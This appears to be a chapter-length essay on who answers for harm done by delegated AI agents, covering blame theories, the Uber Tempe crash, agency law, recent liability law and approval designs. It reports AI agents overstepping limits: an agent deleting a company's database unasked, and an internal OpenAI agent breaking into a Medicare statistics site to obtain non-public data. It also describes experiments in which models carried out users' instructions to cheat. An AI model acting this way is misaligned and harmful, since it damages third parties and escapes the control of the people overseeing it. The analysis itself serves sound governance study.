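An organization can delegate actions to an agent in practice while still recording a reviewer's name beside every approval. If one of those actions causes harm, someone has to decide whether to blame the reviewer, the organization, the company that built the agent, or nobody.

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. A person can also be guilty of a crime or owe compensation, and one of these often applies without the others. An employer usually has to pay for damage an employee does at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. Blame and guilt for serious crimes tend to depend on what a person knew and could control, so delegation affects them most. Lawmakers have more freedom with compensation, because they can require it from someone who did nothing wrong.

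### The agent as a tool

The simplest answer is that an AI system is always a tool, so the people who own and use it are responsible for whatever it does. In *Robots should be slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that nobody should describe robots as persons or give them legal or moral responsibility. She says that people own robots completely and determine their goals and behavior, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. On this account, a developer who trains an agent on examples has determined what it does, even without writing a rule for each action.

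Bryson opposes owning thinking beings, although the title sounds like a defense of it. *Clones should not be slaves* (2015) explains that people will own whatever they manufacture. Bryson argues that people shouldn't own anything that deserves moral concern, so they shouldn't manufacture such things.

Bryson also argues from the purpose of punishment. Human justice developed to hold societies together, and it relies on people wanting to avoid its penalties. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson answers that we can't, because an artifact "cannot be dissuaded by human justice". If a company could name its agent as the guilty party, the company would escape the penalty, and nothing would deter the agent either.

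The 2011 British principles of robotics, which IJCAI's *Ethics panel* reproduces, take the same position. Under them, humans are the responsible agents, and every robot should have a person legally responsible for it, as every car has a registered owner. The police can look up a car's owner regardless of how independently the car moved.

Margaryan (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is not an agent*, arguing that an agent in the full sense acts with forethought and intention, regulates itself and reflects on what it does, and that current machines do none of this. This argument would weaken if future machines acquired these abilities. Progress in AI would weaken Bryson's arguments from ownership and deterrence less, since even a very clever machine might still have an owner and not be deterred by prison.

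The philosopher Deborah Johnson also argued, in a 2006 paper, that computer systems are not moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own. But Johnson denied that they are neutral. Designers build purposes into a system, and those purposes keep shaping what happens after the designers have finished their work. When someone uses a computer, the result depends on the designer, the system and the user. So even if an agent is a tool, its user need not carry all the responsibility.

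The best argument for the tool view is probably that the alternative rewards inattention. Suppose one programmer reads every change and another switches on auto-approve and stops watching. If the second programmer is less responsible because they had less control, anyone can reduce their responsibility by paying less attention. Managers are not excused in this way. Spinellis writes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that they "delegate execution, not accountability", and gives the example of Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson hid huge losses. Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. The inquiry found that management had failed to understand the work it had delegated, to separate those duties and to act on warnings.

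The tool view is less helpful in deciding who is responsible. The PocketOS database was lost through a combination of a model from Anthropic, an editor from Cursor, a token from Crane's company and a deletion command that Railway carried out immediately. Crane's company was the user, but it owned neither the model nor the program that ran it. The rule that the owner is responsible, which works well for a hammer, works badly for a service that several companies supply together.

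### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. A person can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they could control it, which requires some ability to predict its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behavior and write a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual takes on the blame. But a machine that changes its own rules through experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which no person seems to have had the knowledge or control needed to be fairly blamed for a harm.

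Current agents don't fit the description exactly, because most language models don't retrain themselves during use. The agents are still hard to predict, since the same model may behave differently with each new set of files and instructions.

The argument is weakest where it moves from being unable to predict a particular action to being unable to control the risk. The owner of a dog with a history of biting can't predict which visitor it will bite, but knows it may bite someone and can put it on a leash. Similarly, a developer may know from tests that an agent often goes too far when a request is vague. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. A developer with those numbers can't foresee which colleague's files the agent will delete, but can foresee such deletions, and deserves some blame for releasing the agent without a safeguard.

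Some harm would remain even when everyone had taken reasonable care. This also happens without machines, as when a tree that looked healthy falls on a car. People call this an accident, and an insurer pays. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is never inevitable, because people can agree while developing a technology that someone will answer for the harm it causes. Her argument works well for compensation but less well for blame, because an agreement that someone will take the blame doesn't make that person deserve it.

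A more common problem may be that several people each had a little control. At PocketOS, the overly broad token would have done no harm if the agent hadn't used it, and the agent's decision would have done much less harm if Railway had delayed the deletion. Each party can truthfully say that its own lapse was harmless without the others. This differs from Matthias's gap because any of them could have prevented the loss.

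### The nearest person gets the blame

Blame may also fall on someone who had too little control to deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flight had given pilots little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

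The best-known case with a self-driving car is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had the job of watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had added that delay to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving.

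Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The safety board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Only the driver, Vasquez, was held criminally responsible. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

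Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. An attentive driver would have had several seconds to see Herzberg, and drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. On the attention view, Vasquez could have been operating the car and had promised to be ready to operate it. But Uber had designed a job that required one person to stay alert for hours while the car nearly always drove itself without trouble, and attention predictably fails in such jobs. Punishing only the driver gives a company little reason to redesign the job.

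Suppose an employer requires a clerk to approve 500 agent actions a day alongside other work, which allows about ten seconds for each. The clerk approves a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, and the fraud would have taken ten minutes to uncover. The clerk could have rejected the payment but had no real chance of knowing that it should be rejected. An employer that knows how rarely people catch bad requests under such conditions can't reasonably treat the approval as proof that the clerk was in control.

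### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent responsibility gaps. They took the phrase *meaningful human control* from the debate over autonomous weapons and set two conditions for people to have such control over an autonomous system.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its situation. An agent that cleans up old branches tracks its user's reasons if it would leave a branch alone after discovering that a colleague still needed it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

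Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to watch the agent. A person could have meaningful control over an agent that works all night, if it responded to the right reasons and the person understood what they had started. Watching isn't enough for control either. Uber's car had a person in the driver's seat, but it failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond properly to someone crossing in the middle of the road, although everyone at Uber would have wanted it to. Tracing was also in doubt, because the driver had agreed to watch but couldn't change the software, and the engineers who understood the software had left the watching to the driver.

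This means asking who is responsible before deployment rather than after an accident. A company must establish that someone suitable will answer for what the system does, and should not deploy it if nobody can. But a company may meet the tracing condition only on paper, by naming an "accountable executive" who signs a form without understanding the agent. Tracking poses a different problem because it comes in degrees. An agent might respond to nine of its user's ten reasons and miss the most important one.

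### Vague goals and clean hands

People often give an agent a vague goal to save time, and perhaps also because they would rather not know how the agent will reach it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls in private and reported them. A reported 1 earned one cent and a reported 6 earned six, so participants could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

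| How the participant reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has written down a lie, but one who turns a dial toward profit can avoid an explicit lie and leave the machine to work out what profit requires. In a repeat of the experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among the half who did.

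The 15% needs careful interpretation because only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as a request to lie. However, changing the dial's labels made little difference, and the main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead of sorting people into groups. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that honesty fell among people who had to write explicit rules, so vagueness doesn't explain the whole effect.

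People instruct today's agents mostly in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were milder. Of the instructions that 390 participants wrote, about 25% asked for some cheating by the participants' own description, which is close to the rate with explicit rules. Participants asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked human helpers. In a later version of the experiment, Köbis and colleagues had people report income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The difference was small, with participants meaning machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human helpers 85.0%.

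The larger difference was that the machines obeyed more often than people did. Human helpers carried out between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced compliance more than general reminders about fairness did. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, so the percentages may have changed. But a human assistant who refuses is a check on a dishonest boss, and replacing that assistant with software that complies removes the check.

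Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) found more cooperation when artificial agents played for people in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. A person who has to fix a strategy in advance can't abandon it when tempted. In the games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated at least 20% of decisions to an AI in every situation, and over half of the decisions about whether to trust another player. They didn't have to justify the decisions they delegated, so some may have delegated to avoid blame and others to avoid writing a justification.

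These experiments used small sums and none involved an agent at work, but they support the tool view's point about incentives. If people were held less responsible the more they left to the agent, a sales manager who wanted deceptive advertising would do best to ask for "more sales by Friday" and not inquire further. It seems fairer to hold the manager responsible for the foreseeable ways of meeting that goal. Köbis and colleagues also advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

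### When the law lets the driver look away

The UK has written a transfer of responsibility into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test if its designers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs someone to monitor it in this way therefore fails the test, even if it steers well.

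Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car is a person who sits where they could take control but isn't controlling the car while its self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, including its speed and signaling. The protection doesn't cover the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be guilty of an offence. It ends if the car prompts the person to take over and the time allowed runs out.

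A person who is handed back control just before an unavoidable collision also keeps the Act's protection if the car's earlier driving led to the offence and they drove as a careful and competent driver would. This prevents them from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Someone other than the user has to answer for the driving. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorized car must have a registered company responsible for how it drives, and that a car that can travel without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that each authorization must specify how the feature switches on and off and where it may drive. The driver and the company can then both check who was responsible at a given moment. A separate 2018 law lets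 victims claim first from the car's insurer, which can then pursue whoever was at fault.

Most of this was not yet in force when Parliament passed the Act. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

Vasquez would have had no such protection in Tempe, because Uber's test car depended on a person watching the road. Users of coding agents don't have it either. They can turn on auto-approve as easily as a driver turns on a self-driving feature, but no authority has tested whether the agent is safe without supervision, and no company has registered to take responsibility for it.

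### Authority, appearance and a grandmother's funeral

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal (the person it acts for) has told it, that the principal wants the action. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the agent may act.

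Suppose the charity manager limits the purchasing agent to $500 per order, and the agent places an order for $900. The agent had no actual authority to do so. But if the manager had told the supplier that the agent handled all of the charity's buying, and never mentioned a limit, the agent would have apparent authority. The supplier could rely on what the manager said, and the charity would have to pay even though the agent exceeded its limit. The charity could try to recover the money from a human buyer who did this, but it can't recover anything from a program.

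Strictly, this is only an analogy, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. American law on electronic contracts treats programs in much the same way. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. The act also sometimes lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system cancel the contract, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake.

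In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

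The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that a customer had no reason to trust one part less than another. It therefore didn't need to decide how autonomous the chatbot was. The decision binds no other court, and a chatbot that only gives information is an easy case. An agent that issued an unauthorized refund would raise the question of apparent authority more directly.

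### Autonomy is no excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the victim was partly at fault. The law leaves the court to decide how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

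The EU's AI Act places duties on both the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the organizations that deploy them. Makers must design the systems so that a person can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Deployers must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and those people must stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and both the Parliament and the Council have backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

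The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a maker can owe compensation for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. A court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove one. EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for data they use professionally. A company in PocketOS's position would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

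The Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents, some of which happened during testing, before any commercial release.

These rules differ most in what they make decisive.

| Rule | What decides who answers | Effect of not watching |
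|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Whether an authorized feature was driving | The user is protected while the feature is on |
| Apparent authority | What the outsider could reasonably believe | None |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Whose website gave the information | None |
| California's AB 316 | Ordinary rules, without the defense of autonomy | It may count as carelessness |
| EU AI Act | Whether makers and deployers provided for oversight | It may show that a deployer broke its duty |
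| EU product liability directive | Whether the product was defective | It may reduce a careless victim's compensation |

Only the British rule relieves a person of responsibility because a machine has taken over, and it does so only after a public authority has approved the machine and a company has accepted responsibility for it. The other rules mostly leave responsibility with people however autonomous the agent is, but differ over which people. That is closer to Bryson's position than to Matthias's, though lawmakers may have chosen it because victims need someone to pay rather than because they think the person who pays deserves the blame.

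### The Medicare portal breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

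OpenAI discovered the breach later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had recorded it by August 12. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. The prime minister objected that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In October an OpenAI executive apologized to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

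OpenAI had delegated by all three measures. Nobody there seems to have noticed the break-in for weeks, the task let the agent choose its method, and nobody can undo the fact that data was read. Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer should be easy, because OpenAI filled all three roles.

Yet it is still unclear what OpenAI should be held responsible for. Computer crime laws generally require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. If no employee knew about the access at the time, there may be no such person. That would be about as close to Matthias's responsibility gap as a real case has come. A civil claim usually requires a loss, and the main loss may have been the staff time spent investigating and repairing the site. The EU's product liability rules would probably not apply in a similar case, since they cover products put on the market or into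 service, and this agent was for internal use.

The late disclosure is easier to judge. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 and took another 29 days to write to the agency. People caused that delay with full knowledge of the breach, so holding them responsible doesn't require a theory of machine autonomy. Australia's government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

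### Bills that would make developers answer

A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would address this kind of incident. Three members of Congress released an outline in November 2026 with safety requirements for the most capable models, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress has not passed it.

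The Medicare breach seems to fit this rule well. OpenAI developed the model, Services Australia was a third party, and nobody intended the break-in. Other cases would be harder:

- Crane's company used the agent that deleted its database, so it was not a third party, but the rental firms that lost their bookings arguably were. The company might have to pay for its own loss while its customers could sue a developer.
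- "The developer" could mean Anthropic, which trained the model, or Cursor, which built the program around it.
- An action may be unintended by the developer and perfectly welcome to the user. The sales manager who asks for results by Friday may be glad of the deceptive advertising, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

Another proposal in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

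The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written two model bills for US states that divide responsibility differently. One would declare the development of the most capable models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and make developers pay for any catastrophic harm even if they were careful. It would exempt deployers and end users. The other applies product liability law. A victim could claim the full amount from a developer, distributor or deployer, and the liable parties would then split it according to how much each contributed to the harm.

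Making one party pay for everything is simple, and it puts liability on the party that can change the model. But it gives a deployer no financial reason to narrow an agent's credentials or keep a backup. Shared liability preserves that reason, though it takes longer to argue in court. Sole liability may be better for rare catastrophes, which no deployer could pay for anyway, while shared liability seems more sensible for deleted files and mistaken orders.

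The legal scholar Ramakrishnan suggests a middle course. Victims who sue for negligence must normally show what the defendant did wrong, which is hard when an AI company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let them take their case to a jury without that evidence if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, such as hacking a government website. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

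### Dividing responsibility among the people involved

Negligence law often starts with a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under this test, a person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. This is the same comparison used earlier to calculate when an agent should ask for approval, but a court can apply it to several parties at once.

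Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks, and each loss costs $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per task. Reviewing a task in full would take $10 of the user's time and catch half of the mistakes, which prevents only $2.50 in expected losses, so skipping the review is not careless by this test. If the hosting company could prevent 90% of the losses by delaying deletions, at 10 cents per task, it would prevent $4.50 in expected losses, so leaving out the delay would be careless. If the agent can ask for approval only before deletions, one task in 100 involves a deletion, and each request costs $1 of the user's time, approval costs an average of one cent per task. A user who turns those requests off may then be careless too.

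Attention most directly affects the user's share of responsibility. A user who had the time and information to stop a visible mistake but let it through should bear much of the responsibility. When actions take effect faster than anyone can respond, the user's share should shrink, and more should fall on whoever set the speed and left out a pause. A user who chose to leave the agent unattended is still responsible for that choice, but if an employer's quota made careful review impossible, the employer is responsible for it instead.

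How much discretion an agent has changes what the user, developer and deployer are each responsible for. If an instruction leaves the agent no choice about how to carry it out, the user is responsible for what it asks and the developer for any departure from it. If the instruction leaves the method open, the user should answer for the methods a sensible person would expect. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up branches takes some risk that it will delete one they wanted, but no comparable risk that it will search for someone else's password, which the developer is in a far better position to prevent. The deployer is responsible for the permissions it grants, so a company that gives the agent a credential with access to everything should share responsibility for what the agent does with it.

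Anyone who knew about an agent's action and could have undone it in time bears some responsibility for the harm that followed, even if they had no part in the action itself. So does whoever controls how long the action can be undone. When nobody can reverse an action, the greatest responsibility should fall on the party that allowed the agent to take it without approval.

The PocketOS case shows how this might work. Crane had no chance to stop the deletion, so being at a computer at the time matters little. Nobody had asked for a deletion, which shifts responsibility from the user toward the companies behind the agent. Crane's company had left a powerful token in an unrelated file and had no recent backup elsewhere, so it should bear part of the loss, though it hadn't realized what the token permitted. Railway could apparently have delayed the deletion with modest effort, since it introduced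 such a delay soon afterward. A court might reasonably assign Railway a large share of the loss even though it did not help build the agent.

Contracts can override any such division of responsibility. A developer's terms of service may require the user to accept all losses, and an individual who pays $20 a month can't negotiate those terms. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Without such a rule, users may have to pay for failures they couldn't see or prevent, while the developer that could have fixed the model pays nothing.

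## Choosing oversight when the three measures disagree

The same agent can look closely supervised by one measure and unsupervised by another. Someone still has to decide when it must ask for approval, who checks its work and who answers for its mistakes. The four cases below are invented, but each resembles a common way of using agents.

A programmer tells a coding agent to rename a function in five named files, then approves every request without reading it. On the attention view, the programmer has delegated the work, because they wouldn't notice a bad edit. But the instruction leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, and one command would restore the old files.

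Another programmer asks an agent to make a slow program faster and goes to bed. The agent works until morning in an isolated copy of the project, with no network access and no passwords. Nobody is watching and the agent chooses its own method, but the programmer can throw the copy away.

The charity's purchasing agent chooses the goods and suppliers, and may now spend up to $500 per order without asking. The manager reads the receipts each evening and can return most purchases within 30 days, at the charity's expense.

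An always-on assistant answers a consultant's email, with instructions to accept any meeting request that fits an empty calendar slot and leave other messages alone. Anthropic explains that always-on agents are idle most of the time and start running when an event arrives, so a new message can trigger a reply at 3 a.m. The assistant has few choices to make, but nobody can take back a reply once a client has read it.

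All four people have delegated if we judge by attention latency alone, but they need quite different oversight. A bad edit in the isolated copy does no harm, while a bad email might lose a client. We can use attention latency to tell whether someone would stop a mistake in time, but not to decide what to do if they wouldn't.

### Three rules for combining the measures

The most cautious rule counts a task as delegated if it crosses the line on any one measure. All four cases then count as delegation, but so does running a script that renames 400 photos, because it finishes before anyone could stop it. The script makes no choices and its user can restore the names, so an approval step would achieve nothing. Most software works faster than people can react, and this rule would count nearly all of it as delegation.

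Under the opposite rule, a task counts as delegated only if it crosses the line on all three measures. That correctly leaves out the photo script, but it also leaves out the email assistant, because its instructions are narrow. If the calendar fails to load one night and looks empty, the assistant accepts 40 meetings by morning, as instructed. Under this rule the consultant was only operating a tool, so nobody had a reason to plan for the failure. The rule also misclassifies Knight Capital's router as a tool, because the router had no discretion.

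Cases that need different oversight can get the same combined score, although combining the measures seems to avoid both extremes. If each measure scores 0 or 10, with 10 for the reading that points to delegation, the overnight agent gets 10 for attention, 10 for discretion and 0 for reversibility, a total of 20. The email assistant also totals 20, with 10 for attention, 0 for discretion and 10 for reversibility. But the overnight agent needs a review in the morning, and the email assistant needs a check before anything goes out. Doubling the weight of reversibility separates them, at 20 and 30, but then a programmer who carefully reads and approves one permanent deletion scores 20 from reversibility alone, the same as the agent that ran all night unwatched. Other weights would produce the same problem in another pair of cases, because a total doesn't show which measures the points came from.

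A company can get more out of scores if it applies them to single types of action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores sorted the requests into three tiers:

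- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- For about 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- The agent doesn't touch the other 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

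Dayos's scheme works better than a single score for the whole agent because each tier leads to a different kind of control. The scheme still depends on correct scores. Dayos treats requests for access as fully reversible, but someone who wrongly receives access can copy files before the next audit, and revoking access won't delete the copies.

The measures are probably most useful as questions to ask in order about each kind of action:

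1. Can the person undo the action without outside help, allowing for how late they are likely to notice it? If so, the agent can act and the person can review the result before the undo window closes.
2. If not, will someone with enough information really judge the action first? If so, the agent should wait for approval.
3. If neither is true, the designer should remove the action from the agent's reach, or cap or delay it until one of the first two answers changes.

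Discretion affects both kinds of review, because the reviewer has more to check when the instruction is looser. This order is inferred from the evidence on late review and approvals, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

### What Singapore asks of deployers

Singapore's digital minister announced the framework at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to the ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

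IMDA asks organizations that deploy agents to do four things: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to use agents responsibly. It treats reversibility as a factor in how much harm a mistake would do, and autonomy as a factor in how likely a mistake is. Like Feng and colleagues, it separates autonomy from the range of actions an agent's tools allow.

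IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, not at every step. Its examples include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

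Approval requests should be short but make the risk clear. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests refusing it by default. It also prefers limits that the system enforces over limits written into the agent's instructions, and advises against letting people give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Organizations can check whether approvals still work by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA warns that few rejections or very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. As with Claude Code's acceptance rate, neither number is conclusive without planted test requests.

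IMDA wants organizations to divide responsibility for agents in advance. Leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the policies and report problems. Contracts should settle what outside suppliers are responsible for. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also conclude that no single party can make agents safe. Their report on managing the risks of agents, which accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, sets out ten principles, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight.

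One of IMDA's examples shows how hard it is to match permissions to risk. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. This seems backward if reversibility is the measure, because a programmer can usually restore an edited file, while a shell command can do almost anything. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a previously allowed command looks suspicious.

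Singapore has not finished its work on AI agents. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported the government's position in October. A week later, the government released a starter kit for testing agents, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). In November, a minister told Parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries, according to *Who answers for AI agents?* (AsiaOne, 2026).

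### Confirming an action or taking it over

An approval step can let a person do more than say no. Developers who build agents with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can involve a person in two ways. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an assistant that books time off for employees.

With *user confirmation*, the agent pauses before an action and shows the employee what it is about to do, such as request three days off from a certain date. The employee clicks "Confirm" or "Reject". If they confirm, the agent submits the request.

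With *return of control*, the agent prepares the request but doesn't submit it. It passes the details to the company's application, which shows them in a form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can change the date, and the application then submits the corrected version.

This also changes who has to check the request. Suppose the agent has confirmed that a request for three days fits within the employee's balance of five. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, the agent's check no longer applies, so the application has to check the new number against the balance.

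Return of control doesn't always give control to a person. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes control passing to the developer. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the developer's application may show the request to a user, but it may also validate, modify or reject the request itself. A developer could even have the application carry out every request automatically, without anyone seeing them.

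AWS recommends confirmation when a yes or no is enough, and return of control when people need to correct the details. Both give a person as much time as the application allows, but return of control leaves less to the agent because the person can replace its choices.

### Buying with and without the buyer

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, treats purchases differently depending on whether the buyer is present. On April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land, Google announced its donation of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in and paying online. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which added purchases without the buyer present and replaced the "intent" and "cart" mandates described in PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

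A mandate is a signed digital record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. The *checkout mandate* shows the seller that the agent may buy the items, and the *payment mandate* shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Either kind can be closed (covering one exact purchase) or open (setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose).

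When the buyer is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller returns a signed statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that cart.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary fixed code and not a language model, shows both to the buyer. The buyer proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves. The surface signs the mandates for the buyer.
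4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the source of the payment details, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, who compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment. The payment processor makes its own check, and both return signed receipts.

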